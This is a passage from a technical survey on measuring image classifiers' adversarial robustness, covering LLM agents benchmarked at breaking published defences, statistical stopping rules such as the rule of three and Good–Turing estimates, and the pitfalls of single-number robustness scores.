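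Some systems automate the choice and tuning of known attacks. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) use language models to adjust the settings of three image attacks while they run, and can blend the resulting changes into one image. They report that the images fool other network architectures more often. *WMAttack* (2026) treats evaluation as a search for the most damaging settings within a fixed amount of computation, much as Scionis and colleagues treat the selection of attacks. It tests agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, on 46 game and control tasks, so it is not direct evidence about image classifiers. Tuning can make testing with known attacks more thorough, but better settings may not be enough if every available attack leaves out an essential part of the defence.

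*AutoAdvExBench* sets a harder task. A language model receives a paper that describes an image defence, together with its code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. Results for the two best systems were very different on the two sets:

| System | Simplified defences broken | Published defences broken |
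|---|---|---|
| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Agent with the best result on published defences | 54% | 21% |

The simplified versions use defences from the research literature, rewritten to be easy to analyse, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with messy research code. The ranking of the two systems also reverses between the sets, so results on teaching exercises do not predict which system would be more useful to a tester. These figures are from March 2025 and probably understate what later language models can do.

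A successful attack in the benchmark does not conclusively break the published defence, because the benchmark's creators may have used a simplified version or poor settings. A failure by one of these agents is weak evidence of robustness, since the agents failed on most of the published defences. The creators selected 211 papers with public code for the benchmark but could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Someone would have to get the code for the other 165 running before a person or a program could test those defences.

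## Statistical rules for ending a test campaign

Testers have to end an attack campaign while almost all of the permitted images remain untried. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which they do so. What they may claim afterwards depends on the rule:

| Stopping rule | Example for a road-sign classifier | What the testers may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | Two weeks on one processor | What these attacks found in that time |
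| Coverage target | Photographs of every pair of conditions | The images include every listed pair |
| Plateau | No new type of error in 5,000 runs | This method now finds new errors less often |
| Bound on the failure rate | 30,000 random trials without an error | With 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 10,000 such images causes an error |

The easiest rule to follow is to stop when a fixed budget runs out, as with the query limits in attack benchmarks, but this rule supports the weakest claim. A team testing the diverse ensemble from the previous section with a budget of ten PGD steps would have stopped far too early.

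A coverage target needs a known maximum. For ordinary software, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains that nobody can work out from the code alone how much of a real program tests can reach. A target can also be too easy to reach. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) objects that a few images can saturate neuron coverage, and argues instead for statistical tests that reflect how the network will be used.

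The plateau rule is common in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of test inputs. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a campaign reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. But a pause in discoveries is an unreliable reason to stop. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that decodes JPEG images. The time since the last new path through the code often changed several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude.

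A plateau can also hide many rare problems. If there are 10,000 different hazards on the road and a car meets each one once in a million kilometres on average, it meets one of them about every 100 kilometres. After 100,000 kilometres, the testers would have seen about 950 of the hazards, and fixing them all would lower the failure rate by less than 10%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a distribution, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much to be feasible.

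### The rule of three

The usual margin of error is useless when a test finds no failures, because the measured failure rate is 0 and the standard error is therefore also 0, as if the result were certain. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes this problem and a simple replacement, the rule of three.

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a randomly drawn image. If the draws are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

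(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With any higher failure rate, n clean trials would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good except for very small tests:

| Clean trials | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 30% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Exact bound | 25.9% | 9.5% | 0.299% | 0.00999% |

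*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications yet in more than 30 patients.

The bound applies to the underlying failure rate, not to the number of failures in the next test. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of future events. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 35% chance of more than three failures in the next 1,000 trials.

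Testers also have to fix the number of trials beforehand and count every failure. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%. A team that restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first run of 1,000 clean trials will eventually get such a run from any model that sometimes works. A model that fails on one in 200 images (0.5%) would take about 30,000 trials on average to produce one, and the team would then wrongly claim a bound of 0.3%.

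### Why 3,000 video frames may be only ten trials

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Frames from one video are not independent. A camera that records a sign for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 nearly identical pictures, and if the classifier recognises the sign in one, it will probably recognise it in the next.

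A test on ten videos of ten randomly chosen signs, 3,000 frames in all, contains only ten independent trials if the classifier gets either every frame of a sign right or every frame wrong. If it makes no errors, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is 26%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.1% if each frame were counted as a trial. For example, a classifier that fails on every frame of one sign in ten has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of passing the whole test, because the sample may include none of the signs it fails on.

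Real frames fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for samples that come in equal groups:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here N is the number of frames, m the number per video, and r the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video. The formula was designed for averages, so for a test without failures it is only a rough guide:

| Correlation r | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
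|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective trials | 3,000 | 97 | 20 | 10 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 26% |

Even a weak correlation between photographs of the same sign removes most of the apparent evidence. Testers can't estimate this correlation from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count each sign once, however many photographs show it. Photographs of different signs may still be dependent if one camera took them all on the same afternoon.

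Altered copies of a photograph raise a similar problem. If testers add random noise 100 times to each of 100 photographs and find no errors, the 10,000 runs bound the average failure probability on those photographs at 0.03%. For new photographs, the test has only 100 independent trials, so the bound is 3%.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A test campaign that has found some kinds of failure may have missed others. Böhme treats this as the problem an ecologist faces when estimating how many species are missing from a sample of rainforest insects. Each test run corresponds to an insect, and each type of behaviour to a species.

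The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes, uses the types seen exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of runs. If 1,000 runs on a road-sign classifier produce five types of failure that each occur once, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This is because, if we remove one of the 1,000 runs at random, its type is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the five runs with a unique type.

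The estimate is uncertain. A repeat of the campaign could easily produce two or nine such types instead of five, which would give 0.2% or 0.9%. The estimate can also be 0 even when the risk is above 0. If testers record only "correct" and "wrong", and all 1,000 runs are correct, no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate is 0, although the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

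In Böhme's campaign on the JPEG library, the types were paths through the code:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, which might have persuaded a tester to continue, but the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes for the next one. The last row estimates the number of undiscovered paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using the same method to estimate how many mutants any test could kill, which would help when some mutants behave exactly like the original program.

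### Which premises hold for a vision model

The estimate assumes that the chance of meeting each type stays the same throughout the campaign. Random sampling satisfies this, but an adaptive search does not, because it uses earlier results to choose the next input. Böhme expected the resulting bias to shrink as a campaign went on, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. A tester who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

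An attacker adapts in the same way. Someone who tries 1,000 stickers without success and then finds one that hides a stop sign from the vision system will use that sticker again. The system's chance of failure then jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and no one could have predicted the jump from the first 1,000 attempts.

Testers can restore the independence that the rule of three requires by counting images instead of attack steps. For example, they can draw 1,000 photographs at random and run the same attack on each, with the same settings and nothing carried over from one photograph to the next. If every attack fails, the rule gives 95% confidence that this attack, though not necessarily others, would succeed on at most 0.3% of photographs from the same source.

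The result also holds only for inputs that the generator can produce. For example, a program that only rotates and brightens photographs of signs will never produce a photograph of a snow-covered sign from a clear one.

Another premise is that testers can recognise each type of failure, but there is no natural list of failure types for images. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts the different wrong classes that altered images produce, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar misclassified images. How failures are grouped can greatly change the estimate. If the testers in the road-sign example put their five unique failures into one category called "other", no type has occurred exactly once, and the estimate falls from 0.5% to 0. If 40 of the 1,000 runs failed and the testers treat every failed image as its own type, the estimate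 rises to 4%.

The simple formula also assumes one type per run, but a single photograph may activate 200 neurons that no other photograph has activated. In a campaign of 1,000 photographs, the formula then gives 200/1,000, or 20%, although only one photograph activated any neuron that the others did not. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the runs that contain at least one unique element, which here gives 0.1%. In one of their software campaigns, 425 parts of the code had run exactly once after 24 hours, but only 59 runs contained them. When the campaign continued for as many runs again, 58 of the new runs reached something new. On another program, they predicted six such runs and observed three. Across eight programs, a tester who used the simple formula to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used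 their count.

These experiments are on ordinary software, and nobody seems to have published a test of the Good–Turing estimate on a vision network. DeepHunter, a fuzzer for neural networks built by Xie, Chen and colleagues, adapts to what it has already found, so the simple estimate would probably be too low for it. There are other methods for deciding when to stop. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates from the largest differences seen so far in software tests, and *AdaStop* (2026) concerns early stopping when testers select images for neural networks.

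### Measuring a classifier against safety limits with attacks

Safety standards can set failure-rate limits far lower than a test set can verify. *RoMA* (2021) cites an aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ extremely severe failures per operational hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2023 survey in which Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth try to avoid such long tests by using attacks. They argue that dust, lens flare or a failing sensor could produce harmful noise by accident. The failure rate under deliberate attack should then be an upper bound on the rate in use, and testers reject the model if it exceeds the limit. The limits they took from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, are 10⁻⁹ failures per second where a failure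 could kill and 10⁻⁶ where it could injure.

They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a simpler network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and combined them with nine kinds of defence in many settings. Eight attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and a printed-style patch, then altered the same 100 test images for each model. They defined the failure rate as

failure rate = misclassified images / seconds needed to process all the images

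| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Reported failure rate, ordinary images | Reported failure rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.83% | About 10⁻⁴ per second | About 100 per second |
| Simple network, MNIST | 99.96% | About 10⁻⁴ per second | About 0.1 per second |

Every ResNet configuration and the MNIST network fell short of the limits by many orders of magnitude. No defence helped against all the attacks, and every defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

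Some of these figures are doubtful. An accuracy of 99.83% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 99.50% that Bunzel lists as the best of any classifier. The figure of 10⁻⁴ also looks like an error rate per image, not per second. At an error rate of 0.17%, the ResNet would fail 10⁻⁴ times per second only if it took 17 seconds to classify each image.

Another problem is that the failure rate depends on running time. If a network misclassifies 20 images in two seconds, its failure rate is 10 per second. A processor twice as fast would raise the rate to 20, and a defence that doubled the running time would reduce it from 10 to 5 without preventing any errors. Meyers et al. acknowledge the effect of hardware, and report that the small improvements from defences came largely from longer running times.

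The networks would fall short even if these details changed, and even without the attacks. At 30 images per second, an error rate of 0.17% gives one error about every 20 seconds. If every misclassified image counts as a failure, the RobustBench leader of April 2026 would also miss the limits, because it misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images.

The method is much weaker as a way to accept a model. If all the attacks had failed on all 100 images, they could still have succeeded on up to 3% of new ones, by the rule of three. The survey also gave each attack little computation, and Meyers and co-authors concede that stronger attacks could find more failures.

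### From failures under attack to failures in service

That concession means the measured rate is not really an upper bound. Fog or a cracked lens can also change an image by more than the attack's budget allows, so a model could fail more often in bad weather than it did in the test.

As an estimate for ordinary conditions, the error rate under attack is more likely to be far too high, because dust is not arranged to do the most harm. In the PRBench results, mild random noise rarely fooled a network that AutoAttack defeated on every image. Still, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that even networks trained on noisy images made many errors on noisy versions of most CIFAR test images. Testers can measure the error rate for sensor noise directly by using random noise that matches the sensor's.

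An error on one image also doesn't necessarily make the whole system fail. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) links dangerous driving to patterns of missed detections over time. Suppose a car misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and fails to brake only if it misses them in ten frames in a row. The chance of missing the pedestrian in any given ten consecutive frames would be 10⁻²⁰ if misses were independent, but 1% if a miss in one frame always continued through the next nine. The average error per image is the same in both cases, so testers need recordings of whole encounters.

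The right unit for measuring failures also depends on how the component operates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes components that work continuously from those that work at separate moments. Failures per hour make sense for a pedestrian detector that runs throughout a journey. For a model that reads one scan when a doctor requests it, the relevant figure is the chance of failure per scan, which does not depend on processor speed.

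Where deliberate attacks are likely, the number of failures also depends on how often people attack, and testing the model can't measure that. An attack that works on 40% of signs causes no failures if nobody uses it, and 400 if people use it on 1,000 signs.

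## What is lost when robustness becomes one number

A buyer comparing 20 road-sign classifiers can rank them by a single robustness score instead of reading 20 robustness curves. The buyer can also write a minimum score into a contract (such as 60% robust accuracy at 8/255) and check whether next year's version is better. The yearly records on RobustBench show progress only because the norm and budget stayed the same.

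A single score also makes forecasts possible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic images, varying the number and quality of the images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from these quantities. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. Even a rough score can speed up screening. *Auto-ART* ranks ten leading models with a quick score that agrees with AutoAttack on roughly 41 of the 45 pairs, and reports that screening models this way is about 30 times faster.

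Robust accuracy at one budget is a fair basis for such decisions only if

- the norm and budget match what attackers will do,
- or, failing that, the models keep their order under other norms and budgets,
- errors on all images and classes matter equally,
- an attacked image still shows its original class, and
- clean accuracy can be left out of the comparison.

### Attacks outside the chosen norm

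Kang, Sun and colleagues argued in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small changes within a norm or to keep using the same attack. They built ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet models against attacks not used in their training, and found that existing defences gave little protection.

Newer results show how large the difference can be. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests networks with 12 attacks, including StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of changing its brightness values independently. The table gives accuracy under three of the attacks, the average over all 12, and the share of images that survive every one:

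| Training | Clean | L2 | L∞ | StAdv | Average of 12 | Survive all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L2 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 29.38% | 0.79% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| Against L∞ | 85.53% | 59.36% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| Against StAdv | 87.12% | 5.48% | 0.07% | 56.22% | 34.24% | 0.05% |
| Against L∞, with an added penalty | 78.04% | 60.28% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |

The penalty in the last row lowers the score by 10 points under L∞ and raises it by 36 under StAdv. A buyer who requires 50% at the usual L∞ budget would accept the second network and reject the fourth, even though the fourth is probably the better choice if attackers can warp images.

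These figures depend on how strong the researchers made each attack, so 6.34% under StAdv and 50.98% under L∞ do not reflect equal effort by an attacker. Some of the 12 attacks may also be irrelevant to a given product, for example if an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't warp the whole photograph.

### Rankings at other budgets and norms

A model that is more robust than another at one perturbation budget can be less robust at a different one, so a ranking may mislead when the test doesn't match the threat. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under L∞.

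Some of that reordering means little, because nearly every image fails at very large budgets. The networks then have almost equal scores, and chance alone can reorder them on 1,000 images. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks whose L∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the L∞ reordering presumably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still has a large influence.

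Changing the norm has a bigger effect. The next table ranks five of the CIFAR-10 networks among the 20 by the average size of the smallest successful change:

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| L1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| L2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| L∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

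On CIFAR-10, the network that ranks first under L∞, the most commonly tested norm, is in the bottom half under the other three. The order is more stable on ImageNet, where three networks from the same research group are among the top four under every norm. However, all ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained against different norms. A single ranking may therefore be adequate for choosing among models with similar training, but it is a poor guide when training differs. Even so, *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten leading L∞ models.

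### Averages over images and classes

Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of sign, with equally many test images of each. Its robust accuracy is 65% on nine of them and 15% on stop signs, so its overall robust accuracy is (9 × 65 + 15)/10 = 60%, which passes the buyer's threshold.

Shah and colleagues looked for such differences in 17 CIFAR-10 networks by splitting the GREAT Score, the attack-free score described earlier, into one score per class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 networks and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. The networks had been trained in different ways, so the cause is probably the images, since cats and dogs look alike. The GREAT Score depends on a temperature setting and is not measured under attack, but Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

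They also conclude that more robust models treat their classes less equally. That depends on how one measures inequality. They use the range, which is the best class score minus the worst, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes have the same score and approaches 1 when a few classes have nearly all of the total. Two of the networks show the difference:

| Network | Mean score | Best class | Worst class | Range | Gini |
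|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Augustin2020 has the widest range of scores of the 17 networks and Wu2020 the narrowest, which makes Wu2020 look the most equal. But its range is small mainly because all its scores are small, and it is less equal than Augustin2020 when measured by the Gini coefficient. The network with the highest mean score has the lowest Gini coefficient of the 17. The five ImageNet networks show the same reversal, so the claimed conflict between robustness and equal treatment is weaker than it appears from the range. The weakness on cats and dogs appears with either measure.

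Two of the ImageNet networks had at least one class with a score of 0.000. This may not be a failure of robustness, because an image also scores 0 if the network misclassifies it before any attack. With about 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, a class score could also be off by 0.4, according to Shah and colleagues' error formula.

An average can also make a useful model look bad. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that works well on images rotated by less than ten degrees and fails beyond that. Its average over all angles is poor, but it might still work well with a camera fixed upright.

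Errors also differ in their consequences. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* notes that a model comparing satellite images can conceal a real change by missing it, or raise a needless alarm by reporting one that never happened. It recommends publishing error counts and results per class alongside the overall score.

### When people misread the attacked image

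Robust accuracy counts any departure from the original label as an error, which is unfair if the attack has changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined this problem using their own record-holding network. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

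By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. The rest did not clearly show anything. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% (7,371/10,000) to 79.49% (7,371/9,273). This increase is more than twice the improvement in the RobustBench record between 2023 and 2024.

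If people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to where the formulas predict networks will stop improving. A buyer should therefore not treat 100% as the natural target.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Three researchers are a very small sample, and they also misread some of the images before the attack, so some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start. They looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong. Any invalid image on which the network kept the original label still counted as a success, so 79.49% is slightly too high. The problem is also likely to be smaller for weak networks, because an attack can fool them with changes too faint to alter what a person sees.

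A little evidence suggests that some attacks change the class people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that people at a lecture, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the attacker's label for images altered within 8/255. This is more an anecdote than an experiment, because the choices were limited and the note defends the model under attack. Other attacks leave the class intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people stayed above 93% accuracy on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, at every level of difficulty. Testers can check whether their own attacks change the class by showing a sample of the successful ones to people who did not make them.

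A high robustness score also does not show that a model sees as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* generated 1,008 images, each classified differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with them. An average of about 50% follows from the design, since exactly one classifier in each pair can agree with any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

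### The price in clean accuracy

A ranking by robust accuracy alone ignores a model's mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of similar architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate on ordinary images, on average by 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 under L2, about 8 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under L∞, and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. More than half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points. Two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

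Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an ordinary model has clean accuracy c₀ and fails on every attacked image, while a robust one has clean accuracy c₁ and robust accuracy r. The robust model makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

(c₀ − c₁) / (c₀ − c₁ + r)

The next table applies this to the best ordinary classifier for each dataset and a leading robust one, under L∞:

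| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Robust accuracy | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 42.25% | 33% |

Few products face attacks on a third of their images. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and the share needed is lower if errors under attack do more damage. Bunzel keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because merging them into one figure hides information. A buyer who knows the attack rate and the harm each kind of error does can combine the two accuracies, but a single leaderboard score can't suit every buyer.

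### Is there a better single number?

Some of these complaints are about robust accuracy at one budget, not about single scores as such. Scionis and colleagues propose a replacement, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which uses the whole robustness curve. They first build a "defense frontier" by taking, for each image, the largest of the minimum perturbations found for the models in a pool. The frontier behaves like an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. Then

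DOI = (area under the model's robustness curve) / (area under the frontier's curve)

The ten-image example with models A and B shows how this works. It left open whether the entries in one column belonged to the same photograph, so assume now that they do:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 82 |
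| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 101 |
| Frontier | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 113 |

Each area is the sum divided by ten, so the DOI is 82/113 = 0.73 for A and 101/113 = 0.89 for B. At a budget of 8, A has a robust accuracy of 80% and B has 50%. A buyer who expects attacks of up to 8 steps and relies on the index would pick B, the wrong model.

B does better on the index because, like the area under the curve, the index counts large distances heavily. If B's developer raised the distance on image 5 from 7 to 9, the image would become safe at a budget of 8 and the sum would grow by 2. Raising the distance on image 10 from 20 to 30 would add 10 to the sum, but the image was already safe at that budget. The average certified radius gives developers a similar incentive to improve robustness on images that are already safe.

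A model's index also depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a third model that withstands every change smaller than 20 steps on all ten images raises the frontier's sum to 200. A's index drops to 0.41 and B's to 0.51, although neither model has changed. The indices fall even if the third model's distances are overestimated because its gradients misdirect the attacks. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool for others to use so that the scale stays the same. The pool doesn't affect the order of A and B, because the index divides every model's area by the same number. Ranking by DOI is therefore the same as ranking by mean distance.

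On real networks, the index usually ranks models in the same order regardless of the number of queries, as Scionis and colleagues intended. The order was identical with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. But the CIFAR-10 network that ranks first under L∞, with a DOI of 87.7%, has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at the standard budget, while the next two have DOIs of about 84% and robust accuracies of 67.8%. On ImageNet, two networks with DOIs of 75.0% and 74.1% differ by almost 9 points in robust accuracy at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. The index also has to be calculated separately for each norm, so each model has four values.

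Other single numbers also have problems. The L∞-trained network averaged 48.66% over 12 attacks, which obscures its 6.34% under StAdv. Counting only images that survive all 12 is cautious, but the first three networks in that table then score between 0.05% and 1.31%, too low for a buyer to learn much about how they differ.

Shah and colleagues propose penalizing differences between classes by scoring a network as its mean over classes minus half the range. Their best ImageNet network scores −0.07, and the other four score lower. A network that misclassified every image would score 0, higher than all five, because its mean and range would both be 0.

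### Merging vulnerability with completeness

A buyer might still ask for one figure that covers both how vulnerable the model proved to be and how complete the testing was. Suppose two teams test the same road-sign classifier. One runs a quick attack on daylight photographs, and the other runs several strong attacks in most of the listed conditions:

| | Thin campaign | Thorough campaign |
|---|---|---|
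| Attack success rate | 10% | 70% |
| Test completeness | 30% | 90% |
| Average of (100% − success rate) and completeness | 60% | 60% |
| Product of the two | 27% | 27% |

Both formulas give the two campaigns the same score, although the second showed that the classifier is badly vulnerable and the first hardly tested it. If the quick attack had failed on every photograph, the first campaign would have scored 65% by the average and 30% by the product, both higher than the second campaign's scores.

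Changing the weights moves the point at which this happens but doesn't prevent it. A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if the test campaign was good enough to find the failures, so a tester can't treat the two quantities as independent and trade one against the other. For the same reason, Cinà and colleagues score an attack's strength separately from its success rate at a single budget.

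The product in the last row treats every untested condition roughly as a failure, which at least stops a team from gaining by leaving conditions out. But the thin campaign still gets credit for every photograph on which its weak attack failed. The buyer would also have to choose whether to use the completeness figure for conditions, neurons or attacks in the formula.

Completeness works better as an entry condition. A buyer can refuse to consider a robust accuracy figure unless the tester covered the agreed conditions, used the agreed attacks and checked for failed attacks. Once those requirements are met, the buyer judges a low success rate by itself.

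### A reporting profile

A robustness report can include more than one score without becoming long. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests models that recognise where a photograph was taken. It reports accuracy at each attack budget and the loss in accuracy on unattacked images, and compares models query by query on the same attacked images. It also checks that accuracy never rises with the budget, falls to about zero at a very large budget, and stays the same when the attack gets five times as many steps. For one pretrained model, a change of 1/255 reduced the share of correct first answers to 0% on all four test sets.

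The following profile fits on one page. It describes a ResNet-18 that Rade trained against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures combine the results of Scionis and colleagues with those of Shah and colleagues, who appear to have tested the same network:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Any wrong label; full access to the network; L2 budget of 0.5 |
| Clean accuracy | Missing (ordinary ResNet-18: 93.02%) |
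| Robust accuracy | 77.1% ± 2.6 on 1,000 images; 76.15% on RobustBench |
| Robust accuracy under other norms | 43.1% (L1, budget 12); 44.0% (L∞, budget 8/255) |
| Weakest and strongest class (GREAT Score) | Cat 0.157; automobile 0.472 |
| Attacks | AutoAttack; a selection of minimum-norm attacks |
| Closeness to the attack frontier (Attack Optimality Index) | L0 99.7%; L1 99.2%; L2 99.9%; L∞ 99.8% |
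| Stopping rule | 12,000 queries per image for the selection |
| Not tested | Warping, colour changes, patches, printed attacks, weather |
| People's reading of the attacked images | Not checked |

A buyer who saw only the 77.1% would not know that the figure falls to 44.0% under L∞ attacks, or that the network is much less robust on images of cats than on images of cars. The last two rows matter as much as the results because they show which questions remain open. The clean accuracy row is empty because the tables that supply the other figures omit it. Without it, nobody can calculate the attack success rate on those 1,000 images or tell how much accuracy the network gave up for robustness.
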